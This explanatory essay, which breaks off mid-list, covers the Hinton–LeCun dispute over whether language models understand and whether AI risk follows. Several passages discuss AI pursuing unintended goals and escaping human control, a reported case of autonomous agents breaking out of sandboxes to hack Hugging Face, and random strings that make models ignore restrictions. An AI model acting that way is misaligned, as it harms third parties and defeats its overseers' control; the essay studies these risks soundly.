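# LeCun and Hinton on whether large language models understand and can lead to human-level AI

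## What do Hinton and LeCun disagree about, and what does it have to do with AI risk?

Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio are computer scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computing, for their work on deep learning. Deep learning is the training of large neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Hinton, an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto, worked at Google until 2023. LeCun is a professor at New York University and was chief AI scientist at Meta. He left Meta in late 2025 and started his own company, AMI Labs, according to the trade publication Capacity.

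Since 2023 Hinton and LeCun have disagreed in public about large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and its rivals. Hinton thinks these models understand what they say and that machines will soon be more intelligent than people. LeCun thinks the models are useful products but won't lead to human-level AI, by which he means AI that can do what people can do across all domains, including the physical world. They also disagree about whether AI could one day take control from people, and each connects that question to his view of what the models can do.

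### What a language model does

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next token. A token is a word or a piece of a word, the unit that an LLM reads and writes. Suppose the text so far is "The glass rolled off the table and". The network computes a probability for every token it knows: say 0.4 for "fell", 0.3 for "shattered" and almost nothing for "sang" (the numbers are only for illustration). The program picks one token, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. Generation of this kind is autoregressive: output comes one token at a time, each conditioned on all the tokens before it. In symbols, the probability of a text of n tokens is a product of such predictions:

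p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Training adjusts the weights so that real text gets a high probability.

A world model is an internal representation of how some part of the world is and how it changes. Anyone who knows that glass is brittle and that things fall has one for the scene above. LeCun uses the term more strictly. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation with James Manyika of Google, he defines a world model as a predictor that takes the state of the world at time t and an imagined action, and returns the state at time t + 1. If the state is a glass near the edge of a table, the predictor should return a broken glass on the floor for the action "push" and a whole glass in someone's hand for "catch". A system with such a predictor can try out actions internally and choose the one with the best result before acting.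 LeCun calls this planning, and he says that a pure LLM has no equivalent of it.

### Two questions that come apart

Hinton has argued that a system has to understand what people are saying to be really good at predicting the next word, so training it to predict words forces it to understand. The statistician Andrew Gelman replied in *I disagree with Geoff Hinton regarding "glorified autocomplete"* (2023) that people often answer by shallow pattern-matching, and that Hinton had failed to separate this from logical thinking. If Gelman is right, a system could correctly complete a sentence about glass with "shattered" through either pattern-matching or logical thinking.

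The argument predates Hinton and LeCun's disagreement. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) surveyed an already heated dispute over whether the models understand language, and the physical and social situations it encodes, "in any important sense". The answer depends heavily on what counts as important. Hinton gave a plain yes to an audience at his own university in autumn 2023, according to the University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk*. LeCun's answer is less clear. When asked in a debate with the Google physicist Adam Brown whether LLMs understand meaning, he replied "Sort of", according to Thoughtful Technologist's *Do LLMs Understand?* He thinks they lack contact with anything other than text, and he told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that intelligence cannot appear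 without "some grounding in some reality" (*Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*).

LeCun firmly rejects the separate claim that building on LLMs can lead to human-level AI. He argues in the conversation with Manyika that an intelligent system solves a new problem by searching among possible answers and checking them, whereas an LLM just produces tokens in order. He grants that some newer systems generate many candidate sequences and use a second network to pick the best, but he calls those systems "no longer pure LLMs" and their search very primitive.

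Whether LLMs understand and whether they can lead to human-level AI are separate questions. Someone might accept that an LLM understands a recipe, because it can explain the steps, adapt them and spot a mistake, but still doubt that training on more text will ever teach it to cook. Someone else might reserve the word "understand" for conscious beings but still expect LLMs to match people at every task. The second question matters more for the debate about risk, because a system able to outwit its operators would be dangerous whether or not philosophers thought it understood meaning.

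Neither Hinton nor LeCun doubts that human-level machines are possible. LeCun told Manyika he had no doubt that machines would eventually be as intelligent as humans in all domains, but he expects this to take a few conceptual breakthroughs that nobody has made yet. The two disagree about how to build such machines, and therefore about how long it will take.

### The public exchanges

Hinton and LeCun argued on the same side until 2023. VentureBeat noted that in 2022 both were still pushing back against the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and other critics who said that deep learning had "hit a wall". In May 2023 Hinton left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He had come to think that machines might overtake people much sooner than he had supposed.

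LeCun responded to the general alarm at a press event in Paris on 13 June, calling the idea of AI as a grave threat to humanity "preposterously ridiculous". Taylor (2023) reported his remarks in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*. LeCun conceded that machines would eventually outsmart people, though not for many years, but he called fear of a takeover "a projection of human nature on machines". He said that AI would run in a data centre with an off switch, and that people would not build a design they realised was unsafe. He compared the worry to asking how to make a turbojet safe in 1930, before anyone had invented one, and said that engineers later made turbojets very reliable.

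That autumn the argument moved to X. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research group Google Brain, had told an Australian newspaper that big technology companies were "lying" about some AI risks in order to bring on strict regulation. Hinton objected. LeCun said "lying" was a stronger word than he would use, since he thought some technology leaders were genuinely worried. But he thought their worry rested on two mistaken beliefs, that they could be trusted with AI and the public could not, and that superhuman AI was close and would share all the characteristics of current LLMs. The second belief connects his view of LLMs to his view of AI risk. Hinton and Bengio had joined 22 other experts in proposing that companies and governments spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. LeCun posted a photograph of himself with Hinton and Bengio, with a caption about people who disagree on important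 things and stay good friends.

In a sharper exchange in November, Hinton complained that LeCun put a big weight on his own opinion and "a miniscule weight" on the opinions of many other experts. LeCun answered that those experts' assumptions were wrong. An expert should raise his estimate of a danger when equally qualified people put it much higher, unless he has a specific reason to think they have made a mistake. LeCun believed he had such a reason. His earlier post suggests it was that the other experts were picturing future AI as a stronger version of ChatGPT, so his reply to Hinton depends on his case against LLMs.

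By the end of the month several more people had joined in, among them the physicist Max Tegmark. In *Hinton vs LeCun vs Ng vs Tegmark vs O*, Marcus wrote that the two main issues were whether deep learning understands anything and how to regulate AI. He thought Hinton had only an intuition to support his view on understanding, and that LeCun had no plausible argument on risk, "just a hope" that everything would turn out all right. A couple of months later, after Hinton had attacked him by name in a talk, Marcus returned to the exchange in *Deconstructing Geoffrey Hinton's weakest argument*. He complained that LeCun had recently adopted his position that the models' understanding is superficial, and that Hinton engaged politely with LeCun while treating Marcus as if he were alone in holding it.

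After leaving Meta, LeCun discussed the split again in Unsupervised Learning's *Yann LeCun on Leaving Meta, Breaking The LLM Paradigm* (2026), a podcast episode of 15 May whose full title ends with "Why Hinton is Wrong". The episode covers why his views diverged from those of Hinton and Bengio, then turns to the safety of LLMs. According to the summary in Video Highlight's *Yann LeCun on What Comes After LLMs*, LeCun argues that an LLM cannot accurately predict the consequences of its actions, and so he doubts that anyone can ever make one reliable.

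### How Hinton gets from capability to danger

Hinton set out his reasoning again in November 2026 at the Hinton Lectures, a public series on AI safety in Toronto. According to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), he told the audience that throughout his career he and his peers had assumed it would be good if neural networks became more intelligent than people. He now thinks that superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) is closer than he ever believed, and that nobody knows how to control it.

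Hinton's argument concerns both goals and supervision. He said that being intelligent and wanting what we want are "two very different things". Companies train their models partly on people's ratings of the answers, and a model that has learned to produce answers people like may still not pursue the goals the companies intended. On supervision, Hinton compared a human overseeing a much more intelligent system to a five-year-old overseeing an extremely tough adult, and added that nature offers few examples of the less intelligent controlling the more intelligent.

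Both weak and strong systems can learn the wrong goal. If a navigation program does, its owner can simply switch it off. The mistake becomes hard to correct only when the system is more capable than its supervisors. If LLMs already understand, as Hinton believes, and are improving quickly, they will soon reach that point, perhaps before anyone has found a way to deal with it. The argument still holds if LeCun is right about LLMs, but it is much less urgent.

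Hinton has often warned about AI risk. Constantin (2026), in *'We're creating alien beings'*, reported that in October 2026 he joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI. In early November he told the Guardian that humans might turn out to have been better off never developing the technology, and that by the end of 2027 it could cause a major accident, such as temporarily knocking out banking or electricity (Booth, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton*). On 20 November Kennedy (2026), in *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming*, reported him saying that people are creating "alien beings" that could threaten mankind. A blackout would be much less serious than a loss of human control, and evidence that AI could cause a blackout would be weak evidence that humans could lose control of it.

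### How LeCun gets from capability to calm

To take control from people, a system would have to predict how they would respond and choose its actions accordingly. This is planning in LeCun's sense, and he says LLMs cannot do it, but he wants to build later systems that can. In his proposed design, objective-driven AI, the system searches for actions whose predicted results best meet set goals and constraints. Safety would be one of the constraints. In the example of the glass, the search would reject any action predicted to result in broken glass.

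He also thinks that greater intelligence need not bring greater authority. In the conversation with Manyika, he likened future AI to a staff of research assistants who may be better at research than the person directing them. He said it is great to work with people smarter than you, and that "we will still be their boss". He compared this to a PhD adviser's relationship with a student, but acknowledged that the comparison is imperfect because an adviser eventually wants the student to become autonomous.

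This answers Hinton's remark about nature, since professors do direct students who are cleverer than they are. But a student shares most of the professor's interests and lives under the same laws, and Hinton doubts that an AI would share our interests. The constraints raise a similar doubt, because a search that avoids broken glass will avoid only outcomes that the system predicts and the designer thought to forbid. LeCun's turbojet analogy is limited too. Engineers made jet engines safe over decades by studying the ones that failed, which works only if each failure leaves someone able to study it.

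LeCun's optimism, then, rests mostly on confidence in engineering and in the time available for it. The weakness of LLMs provides that time, but it doesn't make the later systems safe. Those systems would be planners, the kind of machine Hinton's argument is about.

LeCun's latest statement is his most dismissive. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), a Fortune interview published on 1 October, describes him as the only one of the three laureates not deeply concerned about the risks of AI. He said he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He had "zero concerns" about a recent run of incidents, including one in July in which OpenAI's agents, acting autonomously, hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He said the agents had done "exactly what they've been asked to do" and blamed the sandboxes, the closed environments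 that should have held them, which he called "leaky and horribly designed".

He may well be right about the sandboxes. But agents built on LLMs broke into another company's systems without anyone directing each step, and without the kind of world model LeCun says they need. A break-in is far less serious than extinction, but it is a reason not to conclude too quickly that a system that cannot plan, in LeCun's strict sense, cannot do serious harm on its own. Agents that do what they were asked in a way nobody wanted are also close to the problem Hinton describes when he distinguishes the answers people reward from the goals they had in mind.

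### Does a view of capability settle a view of risk?

LeCun called LLMs "intrinsically unsafe" in a May 2024 interview with the Financial Times, excerpted in Slashdot's *Meta AI Chief Says Large Language Models Will Not Reach Human Intelligence*, because they answer accurately only if they have had the right training data. By 2026 he was emphasizing their failure to predict consequences. He means that LLMs are unreliable, which is a different danger from the one that concerns Hinton. If LLMs cannot foresee what their actions will lead to, as LeCun argues, they will not plot against anyone, but they are also a poor choice for running a power station.

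Other people in the dispute combine the views differently. Marcus agrees with LeCun that the models' understanding is superficial, but sides with Hinton on risk. Ng does the reverse. In a recorded conversation he agreed with Hinton that LLMs understand the world, but VentureBeat quoted him as saying that his greatest fear for AI was that "overhyped risks (such as human extinction)" would let lobbyists push through rules that suppress open-source software and crush innovation. LeCun shares that fear. In 2023 he called it a mistake to keep research "under lock and key", and in 2026 he told Fortune that the warnings from the heads of AI companies were "incredibly destructive". So the optimists and the worried disagree partly about how much harm caution would do, and that doesn't depend on how a language model works inside.

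Bengio, who knows the technology as well as Hinton and LeCun do, doubts parts of the models' reasoning but shares Hinton's worry. In the autumn of 2023 he wrote that the risks were keeping him up at night, especially when he thought about his grandson. He has since said that even a 1% chance of something going really badly wrong is unacceptable to him. Someone with that standard can be alarmed while still unsure whether LLMs understand or will reach human level.

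## Why does Hinton say that language models understand?

Hinton's case starts from a tiny neural network he built in 1985. He calls it a theory of how people learn what words mean, and he regards today's LLMs as its descendants. According to *Why the godfather of AI says skeptics are underestimating AI's abilities* (Buntz, 2024), a report on a talk Hinton gave in Las Vegas, the network had around 1,000 weights and 100 training examples. LLMs have billions or trillions of weights. The small network is useful for Hinton's argument because, unlike with LLMs, he could look inside it and see what it had learned.

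### The family-tree network

The network learned facts about two invented families, one English and one Italian, with twelve people in each. Hinton, Srivastava and Swersky, in *Learning to predict the next word*, a set of lecture slides, write the facts as strings of three words, such as "Colin has-father James". There are twelve relationships in all, including father, wife and niece. The network takes the first two words and predicts the third, in four steps:

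1. Each person has an input unit, and so does each relationship. "Colin" and "has-father" switch on one unit each. Nothing in this input indicates that Colin resembles anybody else.
2. A set of weights turns "Colin" into activity in six further units. These six numbers are Colin's features. Other weights produce features for "has-father".
3. A middle layer combines the two sets of features and produces features for the answer.
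4. A last set of weights turns those into a score for each of the 24 people.

The weights started out random, so the first predictions were useless. Backpropagation, the training algorithm, sends the error in each answer back through the network and computes for every weight whether a small increase or decrease would have reduced the error. After many passes through the examples, with slight adjustments each time, the six units for a person represented nationality, generation and branch of the family, even though the input didn't specify anyone's generation.

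Colin belongs to the third generation, and a father is one generation above his child, so the answer to "has-father" must be in the second. Colin is English, which narrows the answer to six people. A father is a man, so only James and Colin's two uncles remain, and the other features must distinguish James from the uncles.

If Hinton had left "Colin has-father James" out of the training examples, a program that only counted which names occur together would have done badly on it, because it would have seen Colin with several relatives but never with James. Hinton made this point about the cases he held back for testing in his paper on the network, *Learning distributed representations of concepts*. The network can do better because Colin has a sister, Charlotte, with the same mother and uncles. Training gives the two children similar features, so what the network has learned about Charlotte's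 father carries over to Colin. When Hinton held back four facts, the network got about three-quarters of them right. Four facts make a very small test, but random guessing among 24 people would succeed only about 4% of the time.

### Two theories of meaning

Cognitive scientists had long argued over what it is to have a concept. One theory was that a concept is a set of features, so "lion" and "tiger" are close in meaning because both animals are large, carnivorous and feline. The other was that a word's meaning lies in its relations to other words, which a diagram of labelled links would capture better than a list of features.

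Hinton's network has both features and relations. It represents James as a pattern of features, which it learned only because they help predict who is related to whom. It computes the relations from the features when it runs, rather than storing them as a diagram or sentences.

The same method works for ordinary language. In the slides' example, a program has been given the sentence "the cat got squashed in the garden on Friday". This should help it with "the dog got flattened in the yard on Monday". A program that counts three-word phrases gets no help, because the important words are all different, but the first sentence does help a network that has learned similar features for "cat" and "dog". About ten years after Hinton's experiment, Bengio showed that much the same network, made much bigger, worked on real text.

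Hinton told the Las Vegas audience that LLMs turn words into features, let the features interact, and use the result to predict the features of the next word. "That is understanding," he said. He also thinks people understand language in much the same way. In a podcast transcript published by The Singju Post (2026), he compared this kind of explanation to the physics of gases, in which atoms too small to see explain why a gas heats up when compressed. Similarly, he thinks the activity of many neurons underlies the words and symbols we are aware of. So his definition is a scientific hypothesis about what understanding is, and he supports it by arguing that the main rival theory, which explains language by symbolic rules, never worked.

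If this definition is right, the 1985 network understood something, even though its only information about fathers was their place in two family trees. Hinton can accept this if understanding comes in degrees. Anyone who finds it absurd will want to add a condition to the definition, and LLMs might not meet that condition.

### Does good prediction require understanding?

Hinton explained his argument about next-word prediction in full in Mounk's interview *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence*. A system can predict the next word moderately well with only a table of common phrases, in which "chips" follows "fish and". But if the text so far is a question and the next word begins the answer, a system that hasn't understood the question will predict badly.

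Hinton is clearly right that a language model can't predict text well just by looking it up in a table of stored text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible strings of 20 tokens, far more than the atoms in the observable universe. Almost any long text is new, and a system that predicts new text well must have learned something more general than a record of old text.

This something could be a large collection of shallow patterns, as Gelman suggested, rather than understanding. Hinton himself wrote in his slides, about speech recognition, that words "can be predicted quite well without full understanding". This is consistent with his argument, since predicting quite well is easier than predicting as well as possible. But then whether a particular model must understand depends on how well it predicts, and Hinton doesn't say how good the predictions have to be. His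 argument gives a reason to expect more understanding as prediction improves, but it can't show that any given model understands.

### The paint puzzle

Hinton also points to what the models can do. In a talk the week he announced his departure from Google in May 2023, he described a puzzle he had given GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model (Coconote's machine transcript, *Hinton's Insights on AI's Future*). In the puzzle, some rooms in his house are white, some blue and some yellow, and yellow paint fades to white within a year. He asked what he should do if he wanted every room to be white in two years' time. GPT-4 told him to paint the blue rooms yellow.

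Hinton hadn't expected GPT-4 to solve the puzzle about fading paint. It requires a grasp of what fading is and of the order in which things happen, and he said this kind of common sense had been very hard for symbolic AI. When he repeated the test on camera for CBS News' *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks* (2023), GPT-4 gave a more conventional answer, which was to repaint the blue rooms and leave the yellow ones alone. It added that painting the yellow rooms white would waste resources and might leave the colour slightly off, which Hinton said he hadn't thought of.

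The stranger answer, yellow paint, is arguably the better evidence of understanding because it works only under the rule Hinton had just made up. A program that echoed what people usually write about decorating would have recommended white. But a person with a good grasp of why people paint rooms would probably have said white too. Hinton put GPT-4's reasoning at "an IQ of like 80 or 90".

One puzzle can't show much about whether GPT-4 understands. *GPT-4 Can't Reason* (Arkoudas, 2023) bases its conclusion on the model's answers to 21 varied reasoning problems. Marcus, in *Further Trouble in Hinton City*, pointed to evidence that trivial changes to a test, such as reordering the options in a multiple-choice question, could alter the ranking of models. He argued that a system with deep understanding wouldn't be so easily affected. To answer him, Hinton would have needed to test the model on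 many versions of the paint puzzle, with different colours and fading times, including some in which the trick fails.

### Do mistakes show a lack of understanding?

LLMs sometimes invent facts, and critics take this as a sign that LLMs don't know what they are talking about. Hinton replies that people do it too. He prefers to call it confabulation, the psychologists' word for filling gaps in memory with plausible inventions. In Rothman (2023), *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built*, he gives the example of John Dean, Richard Nixon's White House counsel, who described conversations about Watergate before he knew they had been taped. Dean got details wrong and mixed up who had said what, but the gist was right. Hinton thinks that people construct memories afresh each time rather than retrieving them from a store, and that LLMs do the same.

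Marcus objected that people rarely make things up wholesale. ChatGPT had claimed that he owned a pet chicken named Henrietta, and he said he had never met a person who would invent such a thing except as a joke. He also denied that the models always construct their answers anew. Hinton had said that they store weights and no text. But in its lawsuit against OpenAI, the New York Times gave about a hundred examples of ChatGPT reproducing long passages from brief prompts, so weights can evidently store a text well enough to reproduce it.

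Hinton needs to show only that a false memory is compatible with understanding, and he does, because Dean plainly understood what a conversation was. But Marcus also made a more general point, that the same behaviour can have different causes. If we therefore can't treat a model's errors as human errors, we should also be careful about treating its successes as human understanding.

### Other definitions

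Chen, Grimm and colleagues, in *Machine understanding*, a 2026 review of the philosophy and cognitive science, compare two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One, LOOK-UP, has a table of real measurements and scores 83% on a test. The other, EQUATION, computes the distance d from the time t and the strength of gravity g:

d = ½gt²

EQUATION ignores air resistance and scores only 76%. Someone who identifies understanding with test scores will say that LOOK-UP understands falling objects better, at least until the test includes a time missing from its table. Someone who thinks understanding depends on a system's internal workings will say that EQUATION does, because it represents how distance depends on time.

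Hinton defines understanding by a model's internal workings, but most of his evidence about LLMs concerns their performance. Chen and colleagues point out that performance is only indirect evidence on a definition like his. In 1985, Hinton could directly inspect the features in his small network. He admits that nobody can yet say exactly how the large networks do what they do, so he is inferring that they work like the small one. Researchers have begun to test that inference by examining the internal activity of larger models.

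Other accounts of understanding also require the right history: people can think about strawberries because they, or others they have learned from, have encountered them. LLMs arguably inherit a connection of this kind from the people who wrote their training text. Critics reply that a real connection requires senses and a body, or an intention to communicate. LeCun's demand for grounding is an objection of this kind. Another possible condition is conscious experience. When a mother tells her 13-year-old daughter that she doesn't yet know what love is, she means that her daughter hasn't felt it, even if she can use the word correctly.

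Marcus, who has a more demanding standard, would grant LLMs at most a shallow understanding. He reserves "deep understanding" for systems that can reason about time, space and causes and connect this reasoning to what they perceive. He reduced Hinton's argument to the claim that networks must understand because they often perform well, and he rejected it. One could also object that Hinton assumes what he should prove. If understanding is just the interaction of features, LLMs understand by definition. If it is something more, Hinton still has to show that only understanding could produce such good predictions.

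Hinton's best reply is that he, unlike his critics, has a working theory of how people understand language. This is a fair answer to anyone who offers only an intuition. The reply would be stronger if neuroscientists had shown that brains work as his theory describes, but Hinton told Mounk that it is "a huge open question" how similar the brain's learning is to an LLM's.

Nick Frosst, a former protégé of Hinton's who co-founded the AI company Cohere, thinks models differ from people much more than Hinton believes. When the two debated in Toronto in June 2025, Hinton said that LLMs can have subjective experience and are quite close to people in consciousness. Frosst called them "more conscious than a rock and less conscious than a tree" (University of Toronto, *Geoffrey Hinton discusses promise and perils of AI at Toronto Tech Week*).

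Hinton responds to doubts like these partly by arguing that the word "experience" misleads people. He told Rothman that when people report a feeling, they are saying what they would do if nothing held them back, so "I feel angry" means roughly "I would hit him if I weren't stopping myself". By this definition, a machine can have feelings. In 1973 he watched a robot fail to make out a pile of blocks and knock them across the table, and he thinks anyone would say that a person who did this was frustrated. Few people who think consciousness is special will accept the definition. But the rest of Hinton's case doesn't depend on settling his dispute with Frosst, because a system might understand a sentence, in the sense of representing what it means and using it correctly, without feeling anything.

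### Why Hinton's timelines shortened in 2023

Hinton had held his theory of meaning for almost forty years without being alarmed by it. He had also assumed that making computer models more like the brain would improve them, but in early 2023 he came to suspect that digital intelligence was already better than biological intelligence.

In his last years at Google, Hinton had worked on computing with chips that would learn by changing their own electrical properties, as a brain changes its connections. Such a chip might run on 30 watts, while today's hardware needs a megawatt. An ordinary computer stores a network's weights as numbers that any other suitable machine can load, but this chip's weights would be part of its hardware. Nobody could copy them, and what the chip had learned would be lost when it died. Hinton called this mortal computation in a 2022 paper.

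Digital networks use far more energy, but they can share what they learn. Suppose 10,000 identical copies of a network each study different data. Each copy i computes the change Δwᵢ that it would make to a weight w, and all the copies then apply the average:

new w = w + (Δw₁ + Δw₂ + … + Δw₁₀,₀₀₀) / 10,000

Each of the 10,000 copies benefits from data that the others have seen. Hinton compared a doctor who has seen a thousand patients with one who has seen 100 million and has noticed patterns that the first never could. People have to teach each other in words, and a twenty-word sentence carries perhaps a hundred bits. According to the abstract of Hinton's 2025 Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture at the University of Bristol, digital systems are "millions of times" better at sharing what they learn.

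His other reason was how much the models know. In 2023 he estimated that the largest had about a trillion connections, against 100 trillion in a brain, and yet knew perhaps a thousand times as much as any one person. If so, they hold 100,000 times as much knowledge per connection, and he concluded that backpropagation may be a better learning algorithm than whatever the brain uses. The comparison is very rough. It counts the kind of knowledge found in text and leaves out seeing, balancing and everything else that a brain's connections do. It also leaves out how much experience the learning takes. As Hinton told Mounk, a person lives for only about two billion seconds, while an LLM trains on trillions of examples. An LLM therefore learns from far more experience than a brain does, with far fewer connections.

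These two arguments are about how fast machines can learn and how much knowledge they can hold. They explain why Hinton thinks a machine that understands even a little could soon overtake us, but they don't show that machines understand anything, since copies of a spam filter could pool their weights in the same way. The argument about copying doesn't depend on Hinton being right about LLMs, because it would also apply to the systems LeCun wants to build if they run on ordinary digital hardware.

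Hinton's forecasts changed accordingly. For much of his career, he thought neural networks might succeed a century later, after his death. In May 2023, he said he used to think the existential risk was "way off" and now thought it "serious and fairly close". That October, he told CBS News that in five years AI "may well be able to reason better than us". In November 2026, according to Field's report on the Hinton Lectures, he said that superintelligence was closer than he had ever believed. Because these forecasts are about different things, they show the direction of the change in his views better than its size. The October 2023 forecast is the easiest to check because it is about a specific ability and can be tested in 2028.

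## Why does LeCun call language models doomed, and what would he build instead?

Hinton's case rests on how well LLMs predict text, while LeCun's best-known argument against them starts from the fact that their predictions are never perfect. He presented it at New York University in March 2023, arguing the "yes" side in the Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness's debate *Do Language Models Need Sensory Grounding for Meaning and Understanding?* He repeated it at an NYU seminar in September 2025. The trade publication PPC Land quoted his slides, in which he called autoregressive LLMs "doomed" and the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

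### Why errors would compound

Suppose each new token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of acceptable answers. There are usually many acceptable answers, so an unusual word does no harm. An error here is a token after which the answer can no longer come out right. If e is the same at every token, whatever came before, an answer survives one token with probability 1 − e, two tokens with probability (1 − e)², and n tokens with probability

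P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

With e = 0.01, an answer of 100 tokens is right about 37% of the time, and an answer of 1,000 tokens about 0.004% of the time. A model that makes a tenth as many errors is right about 37% of the time at 1,000 tokens, but only about 0.005% of the time at 10,000.

The algebra is correct, but it applies to LLMs only if they meet its conditions. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) lists three: the error rate is constant, errors are independent of each other, and no error can be repaired. LeCun himself called independence "a very strong assumption" on the Lex Fridman Podcast in March 2024 (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*). Fridman asked whether a model might drift back towards the truth, since the truth is well represented in its training text. LeCun said no, because training can cover only a tiny fraction of the prompts people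 might write.

Models sometimes recover from their errors, though. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, gave a small version of Meta's Llama 3 a sentence that falsely called Mark Zuckerberg the CEO of Apple. The model continued with "Wait, no that's not true" and named Facebook. On other attempts it carried on with the error. This is only an anecdote, but it shows that errors need not be permanent.

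Suppose a model that has gone off track returns with probability r at each token. Over a long text, it must leave the track as often as it comes back. If s is the share of tokens at which it is on track, then

s · e = (1 − s) · r, and so s = r / (r + e)

With e = 0.01 and r = 0.1, the model is on track 91% of the time, however long the text. The chance that it never makes a mistake still shrinks towards zero as the text gets longer, but a model that slips in a calculation can still reach the right answer if it notices in time. Recovery helps less when a mistake has immediate consequences, as when a software agent deletes the wrong file.

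A checker that never accepts a wrong answer or rejects a right one also changes the result. If a model makes ten independent attempts at a 100-token answer, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − (1 − 0.37)¹⁰, or 99%. Ten attempts at a whole 1,000-token answer would hardly help. But if the model gets ten attempts at each 100-token step, and the checker can approve each step before the model starts the next, all ten steps succeed about 90% of the time. In his conversation with Manyika, LeCun acknowledged that computers can check programs and mathematical proofs this way, whereas most other answers need a human judge.

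A better version of LeCun's argument doesn't assume that errors are independent. LLMs learn mostly from finished text, from which the writers have removed their mistakes, so their training data has few examples of how to recover from one. A small mistake can therefore put a model in a situation unlike anything in its training, where further mistakes are more likely. This is a real weakness of learning by imitation, but companies reduce it by training reasoning models on the models' own attempts at a problem. The formula therefore shows only that a model with no way to correct itself would be doomed, not that LLMs are.

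### Objections that do not depend on the formula

LeCun has other objections that don't depend on errors compounding, including one about video. An LLM can assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary, but no system could do that for every possible picture. Even at 256 by 256 pixels, the number of possible colour pictures has more than 470,000 digits. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, LeCun gave the example of a camera panning around a room. A system might predict that a wall will come into view, but it can't predict the painting on the wall or the texture of the carpet. He and his colleagues at Meta tried for about ten years to make networks learn about the world by predicting pixels, and he called the result "a complete failure".

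The number of possible pictures can't be the whole explanation, because the number of possible paragraphs is also astronomical, and LLMs handle that by predicting one token at a time. Software can also cut a picture into pieces and predict them one by one. LeCun told Manyika that many people have tried this and that "it doesn't work that well". His objection rests on past experiments, so a better experiment could overturn it. Some researchers who share his interest in world models still want to reconstruct the pixels. In a 2026 debate with LeCun, Eric Xing, president of the university MBZUAI, presented a design that also reconstructs the original input to check what the system has learned (French Tech Journal's *What does it mean for AI to understand the world?*).

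LeCun also objects that pure LLMs don't search for an answer. They do the same amount of computation for every token, whether the question is easy, hard or impossible, while a person spends longer on a harder question. An LLM can do more computation on a harder problem by writing more tokens, as reasoning models do. LeCun thinks a system should instead search among abstract representations of possible answers, settle on a good one, and only then put it into words. He pointed out to Fridman that people can imagine a bottle turned through 90 degrees without using language.

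LeCun also argues that LLMs fail on questions they weren't trained to answer. Companies pay experts to write good answers to common questions, but LeCun told Manyika that the supply of other questions is infinite, and that on those "you get nonsense". He told Fridman that an LLM ends up as "a giant lookup table essentially". Hinton argues that an LLM can't be a lookup table, because almost every long text is new. Hinton's argument is stronger, because if new questions reliably produced nonsense, users would see little else. LeCun's own examples are narrower. In one, a string of random characters gets a model to ignore its restrictions. In the other, a model fails on a question when someone swaps a few of the question's words into another language. These examples show that LLMs can fail in ways that people wouldn't, but not that they only look things up.

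### How much data does a child see?

LeCun thinks text leaves out most of what people know about the physical world, because nobody needs to write it down. To show how much is missing, he compares an LLM's training text with what a small child sees. In 2024 he put the text at 10¹³ tokens of two bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes, which would take a person 170,000 years to read at eight hours a day. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerve carries 20 megabytes a second, the child has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes, fifty times as much.

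By September 2025, according to PPC Land, LeCun's slides gave 1.1 × 10¹⁴ bytes for the child and 0.9 × 10¹⁴ for the text, so the gap had almost closed. Text collections had grown, but the figure for the child had also fallen by a factor of ten, which implies that the optic nerve carries about 2 megabytes a second. The new numbers no longer support the claim that LLMs have far too little data, but LeCun can argue that a child learns about gravity and solid objects from a similar amount, while LLMs still struggle with simple physical tasks.

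Bytes are a poor measure of knowledge. Vision is repetitive, and Fridman objected that language is already compressed. LeCun agreed, but replied that a system that learns by prediction needs repetition to find structure. Children born blind also grow up intelligent. LeCun could answer that touch supplies data at a similar rate, as he told Fridman, but his argument would then be about contact with the world in general, not sight. Hinton, who counts seconds of life and training examples instead of bytes, concludes the opposite, that people learn from much less than language models do.

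### The debate with Adam Brown

LeCun defended these views in a December 2025 debate with Adam Brown, hosted by the cultural centre Pioneer Works (*Deep Thoughts of Artificial Minds*). Brown said that LLMs understand meaning. LeCun said only "sort of". He granted that they have superhuman knowledge in text form, but called their understanding superficial because it has no basis in physical reality.

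Brown compared LLMs to the products of evolution, according to The Decoder. A simple rule, such as "leave more offspring" or "predict the next token better", can produce great complexity if it runs long enough. His best evidence was the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where a Google system outscored all but about a dozen of the human contestants on problems that were not in its training data. He added that researchers have traced circuits inside LLMs that do mathematics, although nobody programmed them. To the objection that a child learns from less data, he replied that chess programs need far more games than a grandmaster does and still win.

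The Olympiad result is hard to reconcile with LeCun's claim that models produce nonsense outside their training, but it isn't evidence against his claim about the physical world. Thoughtful Technologist reports that LeCun's test for the second claim is clearing the table after dinner and filling the dishwasher, which he says no LLM will ever manage. Roboticists have long known that chess is easy for machines and housework is hard, which they call Moravec's paradox. Brown's evidence comes from the kind of task, like chess, that computers have always done well.

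### How JEPA works

LeCun's alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An embedding, or representation, is a list of numbers that a network computes from an input. A JEPA for video learns in four steps:

1. A program takes a video clip and makes a copy with large regions blanked out.
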